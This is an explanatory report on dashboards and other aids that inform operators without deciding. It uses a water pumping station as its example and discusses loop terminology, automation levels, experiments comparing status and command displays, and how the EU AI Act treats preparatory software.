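# Machine-on-the-loop decision aids: dashboards and other automation that simplifies operation without deciding

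## What a machine-on-the-loop aid is

A machine-on-the-loop aid does routine processing for the person who runs or watches a system, and leaves the decisions to them. It gathers readings, calculates, sorts, summarises and displays. A dashboard at a water pumping station is an example.

Say the station has four pumps with eight sensors each (pressure on either side of the pump, flow, speed, motor current, vibration and two temperatures), and eight more sensors around the site for water levels, mains voltage and the outgoing pipe. Without a dashboard, somebody has to walk round and read forty gauges. The dashboard's computer polls the sensors every few seconds, converts the raw signals into bars, degrees and litres per second, adds up the flow of the four pumps, calculates how fast the intake well is filling, and shows the results on one screen.

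The rest of the job belongs to the operator, who runs or watches the system and decides what to do. Suppose the screen shows that pump 3 is drawing more current than last week and moving less water. An operator who knows the station may suspect a rag caught in the pump, a worn bearing or a bad sensor. She can switch to another pump, send a fitter, or leave the matter until morning. The screen doesn't suggest any of these causes or actions. The computer keeps polling and updating the screen even if she looks away for an hour.

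A machine-on-the-loop aid neither makes a decision nor proposes one. A screen that displayed "switch to pump 4" would therefore fall outside the category, even if the operator could refuse. Rankings and scores are borderline cases because they come close to recommending a choice.

A dashboard counts as automation on the usual definition, even though it doesn't operate any equipment. *Automation*, a chapter in a textbook on human–computer interaction, applies the word to any technology that performs a task or subtask for the user, and a dashboard can take over the task of reading forty gauges, which people used to do themselves. In 2006 the writer Stephen Few defined a dashboard as a single-screen display of the most important information for some objective, which a person can monitor at a glance. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026)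 quotes him and reports that managers, engineers and shop-floor workers all use dashboards in manufacturing. Somebody has to decide beforehand which information is most important and which readings to leave off.

The label "machine on the loop" is uncommon and has no settled definition, but the aids it describes also appear under other names. *A Survey on Human Machine Interaction in Industry 4.0* (2020), which covers networked factories, uses "passive role" for machines that monitor manual work or diagnose the root of a problem. "Decision support" is a riskier synonym. MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, summarises a five-level scale, published in 1995 by the human-factors researchers Endsley and Kiris, on which a decision-support system suggests what to do. A buyer who wants a machine that only informs can therefore ask for decision support and get one that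 recommends.

### The difference from "human on the loop"

The much more common phrase "human on the loop" describes nearly the reverse arrangement, in which the machine decides and acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person must perform a step in the process, such as answering a question or giving approval. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a legal argument about the US Department of Defense, uses the terms in broadly the same way, with "in" meaning direct involvement and "on" meaning oversight.

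Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish "in the loop" from "on the loop" by the person's causal role in the decision. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can block or change them. For example, an official who must sign each permit is in the loop, even if she signs them all without reading them, while an official who has ten minutes to stop a permit before it goes out is on the loop.

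The test shows that an aid is hard to recognise by its looks. Baum and Laux's standard case of a human on the loop is a person watching a dashboard, able to intervene at once. If the pumping station adds a controller that starts a second pump by itself whenever the intake well reaches two metres, the operator's screen stays the same, but she now supervises a machine that decides when to start pumps. She still decides whether to send a fitter to pump 3, as before. Each decision therefore has to be classified separately, and a product as a whole may have no single classification. Baum and Laux treat a self-driving car this way. One car may need its driver's confirmation to change lanes but choose its route by default, so the driver is in the loop for lanes and on the loop for routes.

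Strictly, their definition also puts the operator of the plain dashboard in the loop of her own decision, because no decision is made without her. The boundary that separates the aid from a human-in-the-loop system is drawn around the machine's work alone, from sensor to screen. That work includes no step for a person. It has no request for input, meaning a point at which the machine stops or changes course depending on a person's answer.

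### Four stages of automation

A finer instrument than the word "loop" has existed since 2000. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages, which run from acquiring information to carrying out an action. At the pumping station they look like this:

| Stage | At the pumping station | Who does it |
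|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Polling forty sensors and converting their signals | The aid |
| Analysing information | Adding up the flow, working out how fast the well is filling | The aid, then the operator |
| Selecting an action | Choosing between another pump, a fitter and waiting | The operator |
| Carrying out the action | Stopping pump 3 and starting pump 4 | The operator |

The aid belongs in the stages of acquiring and analysing information, where automation is called information automation. Decision automation covers any machine that recommends, selects or carries out an action. Analysis appears twice in the right-hand column because the computer and the operator both do it. The computer calculates that flow has dropped by a tenth, and the operator works out that a rag is the likely cause.

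Researchers had long graded automation on a single scale, but a machine-on-the-loop aid doesn't fit well on one. *A Foundation of Automation for Future Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Celaya and Aiyer, 2020), an article for people who buy systems for the US military, reproduces the best-known scale, which has ten levels. At level 1 the person works unassisted, at level 2 the machine offers a complete set of alternative actions, and at level 10 the machine has replaced the person entirely. A dashboard that reads forty sensors and offers no alternatives falls between levels 1 and 2. The Endsley and Kiris scale has the same gap, since a system at its lowest level does nothing and a system at the next level makes suggestions. Celaya and Aiyer advise buyers to grade each of the four stages separately. This method describes the pumping-station dashboard accurately, with a high score for acquiring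 information and level 1 for selecting an action.

Baum and Laux point out another weakness of single scales. At level 5, the machine carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. The scale presents this as one more increment, although the person's role has changed from approving actions to stopping them.

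The four-stage model also has critics. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models based on how people process information may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want the field to move away from constrained, artificial experiments and towards the problems of people who design real control rooms. Their objection is serious when the model is used to predict what an operator will do with a new screen. It matters less here because this report uses the model to record who does which part of the work.

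The same division of labour appears in fields other than pumping. Hospital software can collect a patient's blood results, temperatures and drug doses from separate records and show them on one timeline, which a doctor uses to decide on treatment. A log viewer groups ten thousand error messages by type and minute, and the on-call engineer decides whether to restart the server. A warehouse program counts stock from barcode scans and shows how many days each item will last at the current rate of sale, and a buyer decides what to order. A small firm's accounting program matches bank payments to invoices and lists any left unmatched, and the bookkeeper decides which customers to phone.

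### Where the loop terms come from

The established loop terms all describe the position of the human. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) traced the terms through old technical reports to military control engineering. Engineers probably spoke of a "human in the loop" in the 1940s, and the earliest printed use that Anderson and Fort found is in a 1958 US Naval Research Laboratory report. The loop was a control loop, in which a system measures its output and corrects itself, and the problem was the accuracy of missile fire control.

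The phrase was not reassuring at that time. In 1954 the engineers Birmingham and Taylor complained that people adapt to whatever controls they are given, so an equation for their behaviour in one system does not hold for the next. They wanted the operator's task to be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier", and preferred a mechanical part wherever one would do. They accepted that a person might stay on as a monitor for safety, but treated that role as separate from being a component of the system.

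The terms then took on many meanings, and Anderson and Fort list about ten for "human in the loop" alone. Writers used it in 1988 for simulations in which people act in real time, and in 1993 both for people who train an algorithm and for anybody involved with a computer in any way. "Human on the loop" first appears in 2000, in work on touch-feedback devices for handling the objects in a virtual museum, where it has nothing to do with supervision. By 2011 it referred to a person monitoring the planning of drone missions, and a year later to a person actively guiding that planning. "Out of the loop" was already one of many catch phrases in 1963, according to Joseph Shea, a manager of the Apollo programme.

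The European Commission's expert group on AI tried to standardize the terms in 2019. It defined a human in the loop as someone who can intervene in every decision cycle of a system, and a human on the loop as someone who monitors the system and can intervene during its design. The military defines "on the loop" differently. DiNapoli cites an American nuclear policy rule that forbids executive agencies to use AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Because definitions differ, a specification or contract that uses one of these terms needs to define it.

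### Putting the AI in the loop instead

In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) argue that many systems described as human-in-the-loop should be called AI-in-the-loop, because the human runs them and the AI assists. They explain the difference with two examples.

A video service uses AI to recommend what its users should watch. A person may correct an unsuitable recommendation or deliberately feed the system bad material. Either way, the AI takes the feedback into account and then chooses what to show. A physician treating a diabetic patient for a knee injury prescribes oral steroids for the pain, and the AI suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She may reply that relieving the patient's acute pain comes first, or realise that the patient never mentioned the diabetes and change the prescription. People and software exchange information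 in both cases, but the AI makes the final decision in the first and the physician makes it in the second.

Natarajan and colleagues remark that the physician's system exists whether or not the AI is present, which works well as a rough check. Without the AI, the physician still treats the knee, perhaps less efficiently, whereas the video service no longer has a recommender. The pumping station passes this check easily, since somebody can always walk round and read the gauges.

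Developers usually judge a machine that decides by its accuracy and similar measures. For a machine that supports a person, Natarajan and colleagues want evaluation to give far more weight to the person and to the outcome of the work, such as patients' health. They consider ablation studies, which remove one component at a time to see how much it contributed, essential for such systems. The same argument applies to a machine-on-the-loop aid, because a dashboard can calculate everything correctly without helping its operator run the station better.

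Their category is wider than the machine-on-the-loop aid, though. By their account, the AI presents a person with a summary of information from several sources, a set of possible actions and the likely consequences, while a machine-on-the-loop aid presents only the summary. The physician's AI makes a suggestion about her prescription, which is decision automation. Two of their other examples are an AI that generates treatment plans for a physician to choose from and one that gives recommendations to an investment adviser. A narrower example does fit, in which software analyses how students' learning develops over time and teachers adapt their lessons.

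The new label doesn't have a settled meaning either. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2023) had already used it for a design in which the AI replaces the user in the main loop and does most of the work, with human expertise brought in if needed.

### Information and control

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) find it useful to distinguish a machine that assists a person from a person who assists a machine. But they think the loop is the wrong metaphor because it covers two different things, and that rearranging the words cannot help.

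When a colleague promises to keep someone "in the loop", that person will receive information but usually isn't expected to act on it. In a control loop, sensors send readings to a controller, the controller sends instructions to a motor or a valve, and the path returns to the sensors. The normal result is a changed action. Wilson and colleagues attribute the confusion over the phrase to mixing these two meanings. A firm can say that a person is "in the loop" of its automated decisions when the person is only notified of them, and listeners will think the person has control. They call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They also criticize reversed phrases such as "computers in the loop", which they say still imply that a loop exists and reduce many ways of combining people and machines to one dimension.

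Their point is strongest for systems that decide about loans, benefits or job applications. These systems take in data about an applicant from many places and produce a decision, but nothing routinely flows back to the sources. The pumping station is closer to the robotic systems in which Wilson and colleagues accept that a real loop exists. The operator receives readings and adjusts a pump, and the sensors register the change a few seconds later. The dashboard carries the readings to her but does not carry her instructions to the pumps.

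So the criticism applies to the name "machine on the loop" as much as to related terms, but it doesn't undermine the category. Wilson and colleagues themselves distinguish automated monitoring, which supplies information, from automated action, which supplies directives. They add that the information is curated. A builder or buyer can apply this distinction using a diagram of the system with every arrow labelled "information" or "instruction". In an aid, no arrow from the machine to the equipment or the operator is labelled "instruction".

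### Workload and situation awareness

Information can still change how well a person works. The effects that matter most here are on workload and situation awareness, two terms from human-factors research. Workload is the demand that a task places on the operator's time, attention and effort. Situation awareness is the operator's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. At the pumping station, the operator has all three parts if she knows that pump 3 draws too much current, understands that something is probably blocking it, and expects it to cut out before morning. In the four-stage model, a choice of automation is judged first by four effects on people: workload, situation awareness, complacency (checking the machine too little) and loss of skill.

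A dashboard lowers workload by saving time. A round of forty gauges takes more than thirteen minutes at twenty seconds each, while reading the screen takes perhaps one. Celaya and Aiyer warn against assuming that a machine which acquires information replaces the human step of taking it in. The operator must still look at the output and make sense of it, so the machine shortens her work without removing any stage of it. They illustrate this with a notional timeline and offer no measurements. On the same timeline, an operator who distrusts the machine may end up slower than she would have been without it. At the station, this would happen if she read the screen and then walked the round anyway.

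Situation awareness does not necessarily improve when workload falls. The screen continuously shows the operator the total flow and a filling rate that she could hardly work out on foot, and both should help her anticipate what is coming. But when she walked the round, she also heard the pumps. A bearing can start to grind before any of the forty readings changes, so an operator who now spends the shift at the screen may miss it, even though her job is easier.

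## Checking that the operator still makes the decision

An aid can look just like a machine that acts, but a buyer can tell them apart by asking four questions about each decision the product affects. At the pumping station, those decisions might include which pumps run, when a fitter comes out and how high the water in the intake well is allowed to rise.

1. Does the machine ever wait for an answer?
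2. Does it name or rank actions?
3. Does it do anything if the operator does nothing?
4. Could the operator reach a different conclusion from the one on the screen?

For a machine-on-the-loop aid, the answers are no, no, no and yes.

A machine that waits for an answer is a human-in-the-loop system. The simplest way to check for this is to start the program, unplug the keyboard and mouse, and come back the next day. A machine-on-the-loop aid will still be polling its sensors and updating its screen. Logging in and choosing settings beforehand don't count as waiting for an answer, provided the program then runs unattended.

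To find out whether the machine names or ranks actions, the buyer needs a list of every message the software can display, including those for rare faults. A demonstration may cover only the ordinary screens. "Intake well at 1.9 metres" describes the station, while "start a second pump" is an instruction. A product that displays even one instruction is decision automation for the decision that instruction concerns.

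The well fills up whatever the operator does, so asking what happens when the operator does nothing concerns only the machine's own acts, such as starting a pump, placing an order or closing a case. Timers need a close look because they can trigger these acts. A message can harmlessly disappear after ten minutes, but if the machine orders a new bearing when the time runs out, it has acted automatically.

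The screen won't always show that a machine has acted by itself. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces the ten-level scale of automation, on which the machine acts by itself from level 7 upwards. At level 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at level 8 only on request, and at level 9 only if its own program calls for it. An operator could easily mistake a level 8 machine for a dashboard. An engineer can tell which it is by checking whether the software can send instructions to the equipment.

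Whether the operator could reach a different conclusion depends on her as well as on the machine. Suppose the screen shows "pump 3: partial blockage". If the current, flow and pressures are one click away, she may notice that only the flow reading has changed, and conclude that the flow sensor has failed. If she can see only the diagnosis, she can believe or distrust it, but she has no evidence for forming her own. She also needs time to look, and a manager who won't punish her for rejecting the diagnosis. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight of AI that fit this case well: the person understands the system, has the self-control to act on her own judgement, has the power to intervene, and wants what the oversight is meant to achieve.

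A machine that fails only this last check is still built as information automation, but in practice it now makes the decision, so the buyer should treat it as a machine that decides.

### Machines that query a person

Chiodo and colleagues offer a more exact account of systems that request input, borrowed from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute. An oracle machine is an ordinary program that can also, at certain points, write a question on a special tape. An outside function, the oracle, instantly replaces the question with an answer, and the program carries on with it. Mathematicians write *T* for the program with the answers left open, *f* for the oracle, and *T* with a superscript *f* for the two together.

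In a human-in-the-loop system, the developer writes *T* and the person supplies *f*. The only requirement is that the developer can't predict the person's answer, since otherwise she could have programmed it in. The answer doesn't have to be right, or the same from day to day.

A program can prompt a person for an answer and then not use it. Chiodo and colleagues therefore define a *real query* as one where the computation forks and the branches don't all have the same set of possible outputs. Letting a person stop the machine without any output doesn't make a query real.

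They show with a small example that nobody can judge a question in isolation. A machine tries to guess a whole number *n*, the sum of two unknown whole numbers *m* and *k*. Learning whether *m* is even rules out no values of *n*, because *k* could still be anything. If the machine then learns whether *k* is even, it knows whether *n* is even. Only the question about *k* rules out any values of *n*, but it would rule out none if the machine hadn't asked about *m*.

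The number of real queries gives three setups, which Chiodo and colleagues illustrate with a route planner for a car.

In *trivial monitoring*, the machine makes no real query, and the person can only let it continue or stop it. For example, a driver enters a start and a destination, a route planner presents one route, and the driver accepts or rejects it.

In *endpoint action*, the machine makes exactly one real query and halts, and the person's answer becomes the output. For example, a route planner shows several routes, labelled "fastest" or "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one.

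In *involved interaction*, the machine makes more than one real query, possibly with no preset limit. The driver types that she wants to visit her sibling. The planner queries her about when she is travelling, computes, queries her about what she has to bring, computes again, and so on. It may end by suggesting that she take the train or travel on a day closer to her sibling's birthday.

In the mathematics, these correspond to a total function (the machine produces its output whatever the person thinks), a many-one reduction (the problem reduces to one question) and a Turing reduction (the problem reduces to a series of questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers). The distinction between one question and many is partly practical. A planner with a fixed list of twenty yes-or-no questions could in principle show every combination of answers at the end and let the driver choose,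 but she would have 1,048,576 options to read.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction for safety, because every question reveals something about what the machine is doing and gives the person a chance to correct it. But they admit that after many exchanges, it becomes hard to tell whose contribution caused a bad result.

A machine-on-the-loop aid reverses the direction of the queries. This is an inference from the formalism, and Chiodo and colleagues don't make it. At the pumping station, the operator runs the process that ends in a decision. When she wonders whether pump 3 is worse than yesterday, she checks the screen for the answer and goes on thinking. She takes the role of *T*, with the dashboard as her oracle. The equivalent for the driver would be a map with live traffic speeds and no suggested route, which she consults while choosing her own roads.

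The difficulty is that Chiodo and colleagues also count a person's uninvited interventions as queries, because the origin of an input makes no difference to the computation. They class a writer prompting a chatbot as involved interaction, although most people would say that the writer is asking the questions. By that standard, a dashboard with a "last week" button makes a real query whenever the operator could press the button, since pressing it changes what the dashboard shows.

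The answer depends on what counts as the output. If the output is the dashboard's picture, the operator's click is an input to the machine's computation. A buyer who wants to know who makes the decision should instead treat the decision about pump 3 as the output, which makes the picture an input to the operator's computation. Unplugging the keyboard gives the same result, because the dashboard keeps showing its normal view when nobody presses the button.

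Under the same formalism, the dashboard's computer, considered alone from sensor to screen, makes no queries. If nobody can intervene in its work, Chiodo and colleagues would call the arrangement human-out-of-the-loop. This is harmless while the output is only displayed, but it stops being harmless if someone connects that output to a valve.

### The pumping station in five versions

The station's forty sensors could feed five different products. In each case, pump 3 is drawing more current and moving 10% less water than last week.

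| Version | On the screen | Waits for an answer | Names an action | Acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain readings | Pump 3: current and flow, now and last week | No | No | No |
| Status summary | Pump 3: partial blockage | No | No | No |
| Request for input | Is the flow sensor on pump 3 working? | Yes | No | No |
| Recommendation | Switch to pump 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Automatic action | Pump 3 stopped, pump 4 running | No | No | Yes |

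With plain readings, the operator does all the interpretation. The status summary takes over some of it, since the computer compares the readings with patterns of known faults and displays the best match. The summary is still an aid, because it reports the pump's state, such as a blockage, and the operator decides whether to switch pumps, call a fitter or wait. But the computer can now misdiagnose the pump. A faulty flow sensor may cause it to display "partial blockage" for a clean pump, and the operator will find out only if they can still check the readings.

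In the version that requests input, the computer can't reconcile pump 3's flow reading with the pump's current, so it stops adding up the station's total flow and displays a question about the sensor. The operator's answer determines whether the total includes that reading. She keeps every decision about the pump, but the total stays blank until she replies, and she may be out in the yard. The builder can remove the request by displaying two totals, one with the doubtful reading and one without. The product is then an aid again, and the operator has more information than before.

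A screen that shows "Switch to pump 4" is a command display. The operator can refuse, but she is now working out whether to object instead of what to do. She may also have information that the software lacks. Cummings points out that optimisation programs account only for the variables that somebody thought critical at the design stage, so a route planner may send a driver towards an accident it has no data about. At the station, the software may recommend pump 4 while a fitter has it dismantled.

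In the last version, a controller makes the switch and reports it. That is a human-on-the-loop system if the operator can reverse the switch. A ten-minute veto period before the switch wouldn't change the classification, because the controller still acts if the operator does nothing. A box with "Switch to pump 4?" and a yes button combines two versions, because it recommends an action and waits for an answer.

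A software update can move a product from one version to another without changing the sensors or the screen layout. The questions take little effort to ask again after each update.

### Borderline cases

Sorting a list often leaves the decision to the operator, but not always. A log viewer that sorts errors by time doesn't rank the engineer's possible actions. But suppose the bookkeeper's program lists 200 unpaid invoices and she has time for 20 phone calls. If the program sorts them by customer name, she has to choose whom to phone. If it sorts them by "call priority", it has made the choice for her, unless she reads all 200. Sorting by amount owed is in between, since the amount is a fact but she will probably start at the top anyway. A builder can help keep the decision with the operator by labelling the sort order plainly and letting her change it.

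A risk score such as "70 per cent chance of failure within 30 days" describes an expected state and so counts as information. But if the station has a rule to send a fitter whenever the score is above 60 per cent, the score determines what happens and the operator merely passes it on. Chiodo and colleagues discuss a similar legal case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Formally, a person made the final decision after the score, but on their reading the courts treated that person as a mere monitor. The law has its own tests, though the reasoning resembles asking whether anybody could have reached a different conclusion. A score is also harder to disagree with than a reading, because the operator can't inspect a 70 per cent chance the way she can feel whether a motor is hot.

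Whether a colour on the screen is information or a command depends on the operating manual. A red light that means the motor current is above 45 amps shows a state, based on a limit somebody chose in advance, but it becomes a command if the manual says to stop any pump that turns red. The buyer therefore has to read the manual together with the screen. Green can also mislead, because an operator may take it to mean that the pump is healthy when it means only that no reading has crossed a limit.

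A preselected option is a recommendation, even if no text advises choosing it. A form with "pump 4" already ticked corresponds to level 4 in Cummings's table, where the machine suggests one alternative. Without the tick, the machine may still make part of the choice. A form that offers pumps 2 and 4 but not pump 1 corresponds to level 3, where the machine narrows the alternatives to a few. A menu of all four pumps in numerical order names actions without recommending any, so it works like a row of switches.

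The definition of a real query helps classify alerts that demand acknowledgement. If an alarm sounds until the operator presses a button, but the rest of the screen carries on as usual, the press only silences the noise and the machine isn't really waiting for her. If an unacknowledged alert covers the other readings, she can't work until she responds, so the alert is a request for input. If an unacknowledged alert trips the pump after five minutes, it is an automatic action that she can veto.

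An alert can pass all four questions and still affect how closely people watch. In an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues, 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Those who relied on the instruments alone had a far higher response rate, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). People who expect a prompt may stop looking for themselves. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two errors that an aid can make after a long spell of working correctly. The aid can give wrong advice, which people then follow, or it can give none when it should have, and people fail to notice. An alert that never names an action can still make the second error by failing to go off.

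### What happens when the machine is wrong

This sorting is useful mainly because, as several experiments suggest, operators don't cope equally well with a wrong status and a wrong command.

Ice changes how an aircraft flies and leaves the pilot little time to respond. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display, which shows the system's state, and nine had a command display, which shows what the pilot should do. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the type of icing was familiar, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on from one approach to the next.

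Both displays helped the pilots handle the icing better when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, they performed worse than pilots who had no aid, especially if they had command displays or the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work such as medicine and process control, unless the designer can assume a perfectly reliable aid. The study had only nine pilots per group, and it offers weak support for status displays in general, since pilots with an inaccurate one still did worse than those with no aid.

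Crocoll and Coury made a similar comparison in 1990 with a simulated air-defence task, in which participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Some received status information about an aircraft, and others received a recommendation. Wrong output harmed performance less when participants had only the status information. In 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman compared information automation with several levels of decision automation in a simulated military command task that required quick choices of target. When the automation was wrong, people made less accurate decisions with both types, but the drop was larger with decision automation.

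So three experiments with different tasks gave similar results. A likely reason is that a person shown a wrong status still has to choose an action, and may notice while choosing that something doesn't fit. Someone given an instruction can follow it without checking it against the readings.

Automation that only supplies information can still harm an operator's performance. In Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, controllers with reliable automation detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner than they did by hand. Their performance on this main task got significantly worse when the automation was imperfect, and was marginally worse when it tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to raise false alarms. Detecting a conflict means analysing information, and the controllers still had to decide what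 to do about it.

### The meta-analysis and its critics

Researchers call the general pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance while it works and makes things worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the effect on the strength of their 2014 meta-analysis, which pooled 18 experiments. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more at one stage of the work or takes over a later stage.)

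The original papers rarely reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis compared rankings instead. For each experiment, the analysts ranked the versions of a system from least to most automated, and then by results, counting two versions as tied if the difference in their results wasn't statistically significant. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order).

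Routine performance rose with the degree of automation, with an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 studies. When the automation broke down and people had to do the job by hand, they performed worse the more automated the task had been (−0.34 across nine studies). Workload fell with more automation (−0.24), but two of the 12 studies found a strong increase. Situation awareness also fell on average (−0.29 across 11 studies), though only five studies found a loss, while four found no effect and two a gain. Most participants were students.

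After the main results were in, the analysts looked separately at the six experiments that compared support for analysing information with support for choosing an action, including Crocoll and Coury's, Sarter and Schroeder's and the 2007 command task. Among these, the correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown dropped to −0.90. The analysts took this as a sign that the trouble starts mainly when a machine goes from informing to recommending, a step the machine-on-the-loop aid doesn't take.

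The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence for the boundary than it appears, because only two of the six experiments supplied data on breakdowns. Both were small, and nobody had planned the comparison, so the result can't establish a general law. The figure of 0.68 is evidence against the aid. On ordinary days, a system that recommends tends to get better results than one that only informs, so a buyer who chooses the latter gives up some performance.

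In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the meta-analysis's findings outside the laboratory, with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The operators ran test procedures on a pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support, and during the procedures a valve failed to close. With more automation, the operators handled this failure no worse, and their measured situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

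Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was in a plant valve, not in the computer support, and they see no reason why working support should hinder people in dealing with a fault. They add that the study did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, rather than what the readings currently were. Operators did report feeling more out of the loop with more automation, as the model predicts.

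These objections are good, especially the one about the valve. But they show only that the simulator study failed to refute the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the effect exists in control rooms is still an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning base their wider doubts about laboratory models on the view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable.

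Other evidence from complex work is also more favorable to automation. In Balfe and colleagues' *Impact of Automation*, perceived workload in a complex control task fell as the level of automation rose, during both normal running and disruptions. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level. Consistent performance during a disruption is very useful to someone who runs a control room, although a disruption of the work differs from an error by the machine.

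The two sides still disagree about what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson addressed the question in a 2024 article, starting from several airline accidents that show how complicated such failures can be, and later replied to responses from other researchers. The definition matters because the experiments have tested different events. At the pumping station, the event in the nuclear study would be a blocked pump while the dashboard works normally. The breakdowns in the meta-analysis would be a dark screen, which sends the operator back to the forty gauges. The event in the icing experiment would be a screen that shows a blockage in a clean pump. An operator may cope well with the first two and still be misled by the third, so the results conflict less than the argument about them suggests. When the screen works but is wrong, the experiments favour showing a state over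 naming an action, though they tested this on small groups in simulators.

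## How the law separates preparation from decision

Lawmakers often regulate software that prepares a decision more lightly than software that makes one. But they use different criteria to identify preparation, so a tool can be exempt under one law and restricted under another.

A public office might receive 300 applications for sickness benefit a week. Each file holds a form, some pay slips and a medical report of about ten pages. An AI tool writes a half-page summary of each file and sorts the files, and a caseworker grants or refuses each application. One version of the tool sorts the files by date of arrival, and another sorts them by how likely each applicant is to qualify, so that the office can pay the clearest cases first. The EU's AI Act and its data protection law both apply to this tool. An American rule on medical software doesn't apply, but it contains a test that the European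 laws lack.

### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory work

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that normally count as high-risk, including evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. Involving a caseworker doesn't take a tool with this use off the list. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only a system's intended purpose determines whether it belongs to a listed use, and a provider can't avoid that classification simply by adding a requirement for human involvement.

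Article 6(3) of the Act then exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scans into text or detecting duplicates.
- It improves the result of a completed human activity, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished decision.
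- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent grades, and doesn't replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or translating files before somebody assesses them.

Improving finished work and detecting patterns both happen after a person has reached a result, so neither describes a tool that works on files no one has opened yet. The provider of the benefits tool therefore has to argue that summarising and sorting are procedural or preparatory.

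Some of the European Commission's examples closely resemble this tool. A system that summarises medical reports for a case handler is exempt if it only summarises and the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A system that transcribes and summarises a conversation with an applicant is exempt if the handler is present and can check the summary. A chatbot may give the handler an applicant's age, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk.

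The law treats sorting more strictly. Software may sort school applications by the grade applied for, since that fact is already on the form. Ranking or scoring them, or labelling documents "useful" and "less useful", involves a value judgement, so software that does this loses the procedural exemption. Listing benefits applications by date of arrival is therefore not high-risk, but listing them by likely eligibility is, because it affects when people get their money and perhaps whether they do. Even a tool that only flags applications for a person to check for fraud is high-risk, since a flag can lead to delay or suspension.

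The provider cannot make the ranked list exempt by bundling it with an exempt summary. If the two modules jointly influence individual decisions, the European Commission treats them as one system, and the summary loses its exemption too. To keep the summary exempt, the provider would have to offer a separate summariser whose output doesn't feed the ranking.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or economic situation. Grouping applicants by age isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting from someone's medical and work history whether she will qualify almost certainly is. Given the example of the medical reports, summarizing what the doctor wrote seems acceptable, but adding "probably exaggerating" to the summary would not be.

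*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but kept two duties for providers who use the exemption. They must document their assessment before the product goes on the market and register the product in an EU database, though with less information than before.

The high-risk duties now start later, on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. High-risk systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A benefits office can rely on that exemption only until 2 August 2030, the final deadline for public authorities, according to Modulos, a seller of compliance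 software. The examples may also change, because the classification guidelines were still a draft in mid-November 2026, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

The pumping station is an easier case. Annex III covers AI in water supply only when it serves as a safety component, and the Omnibus narrows that term. The recitals exclude AI intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience. A dashboard that adds up readings by fixed formulas probably isn't an AI system under the Act anyway, since the definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output.

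### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

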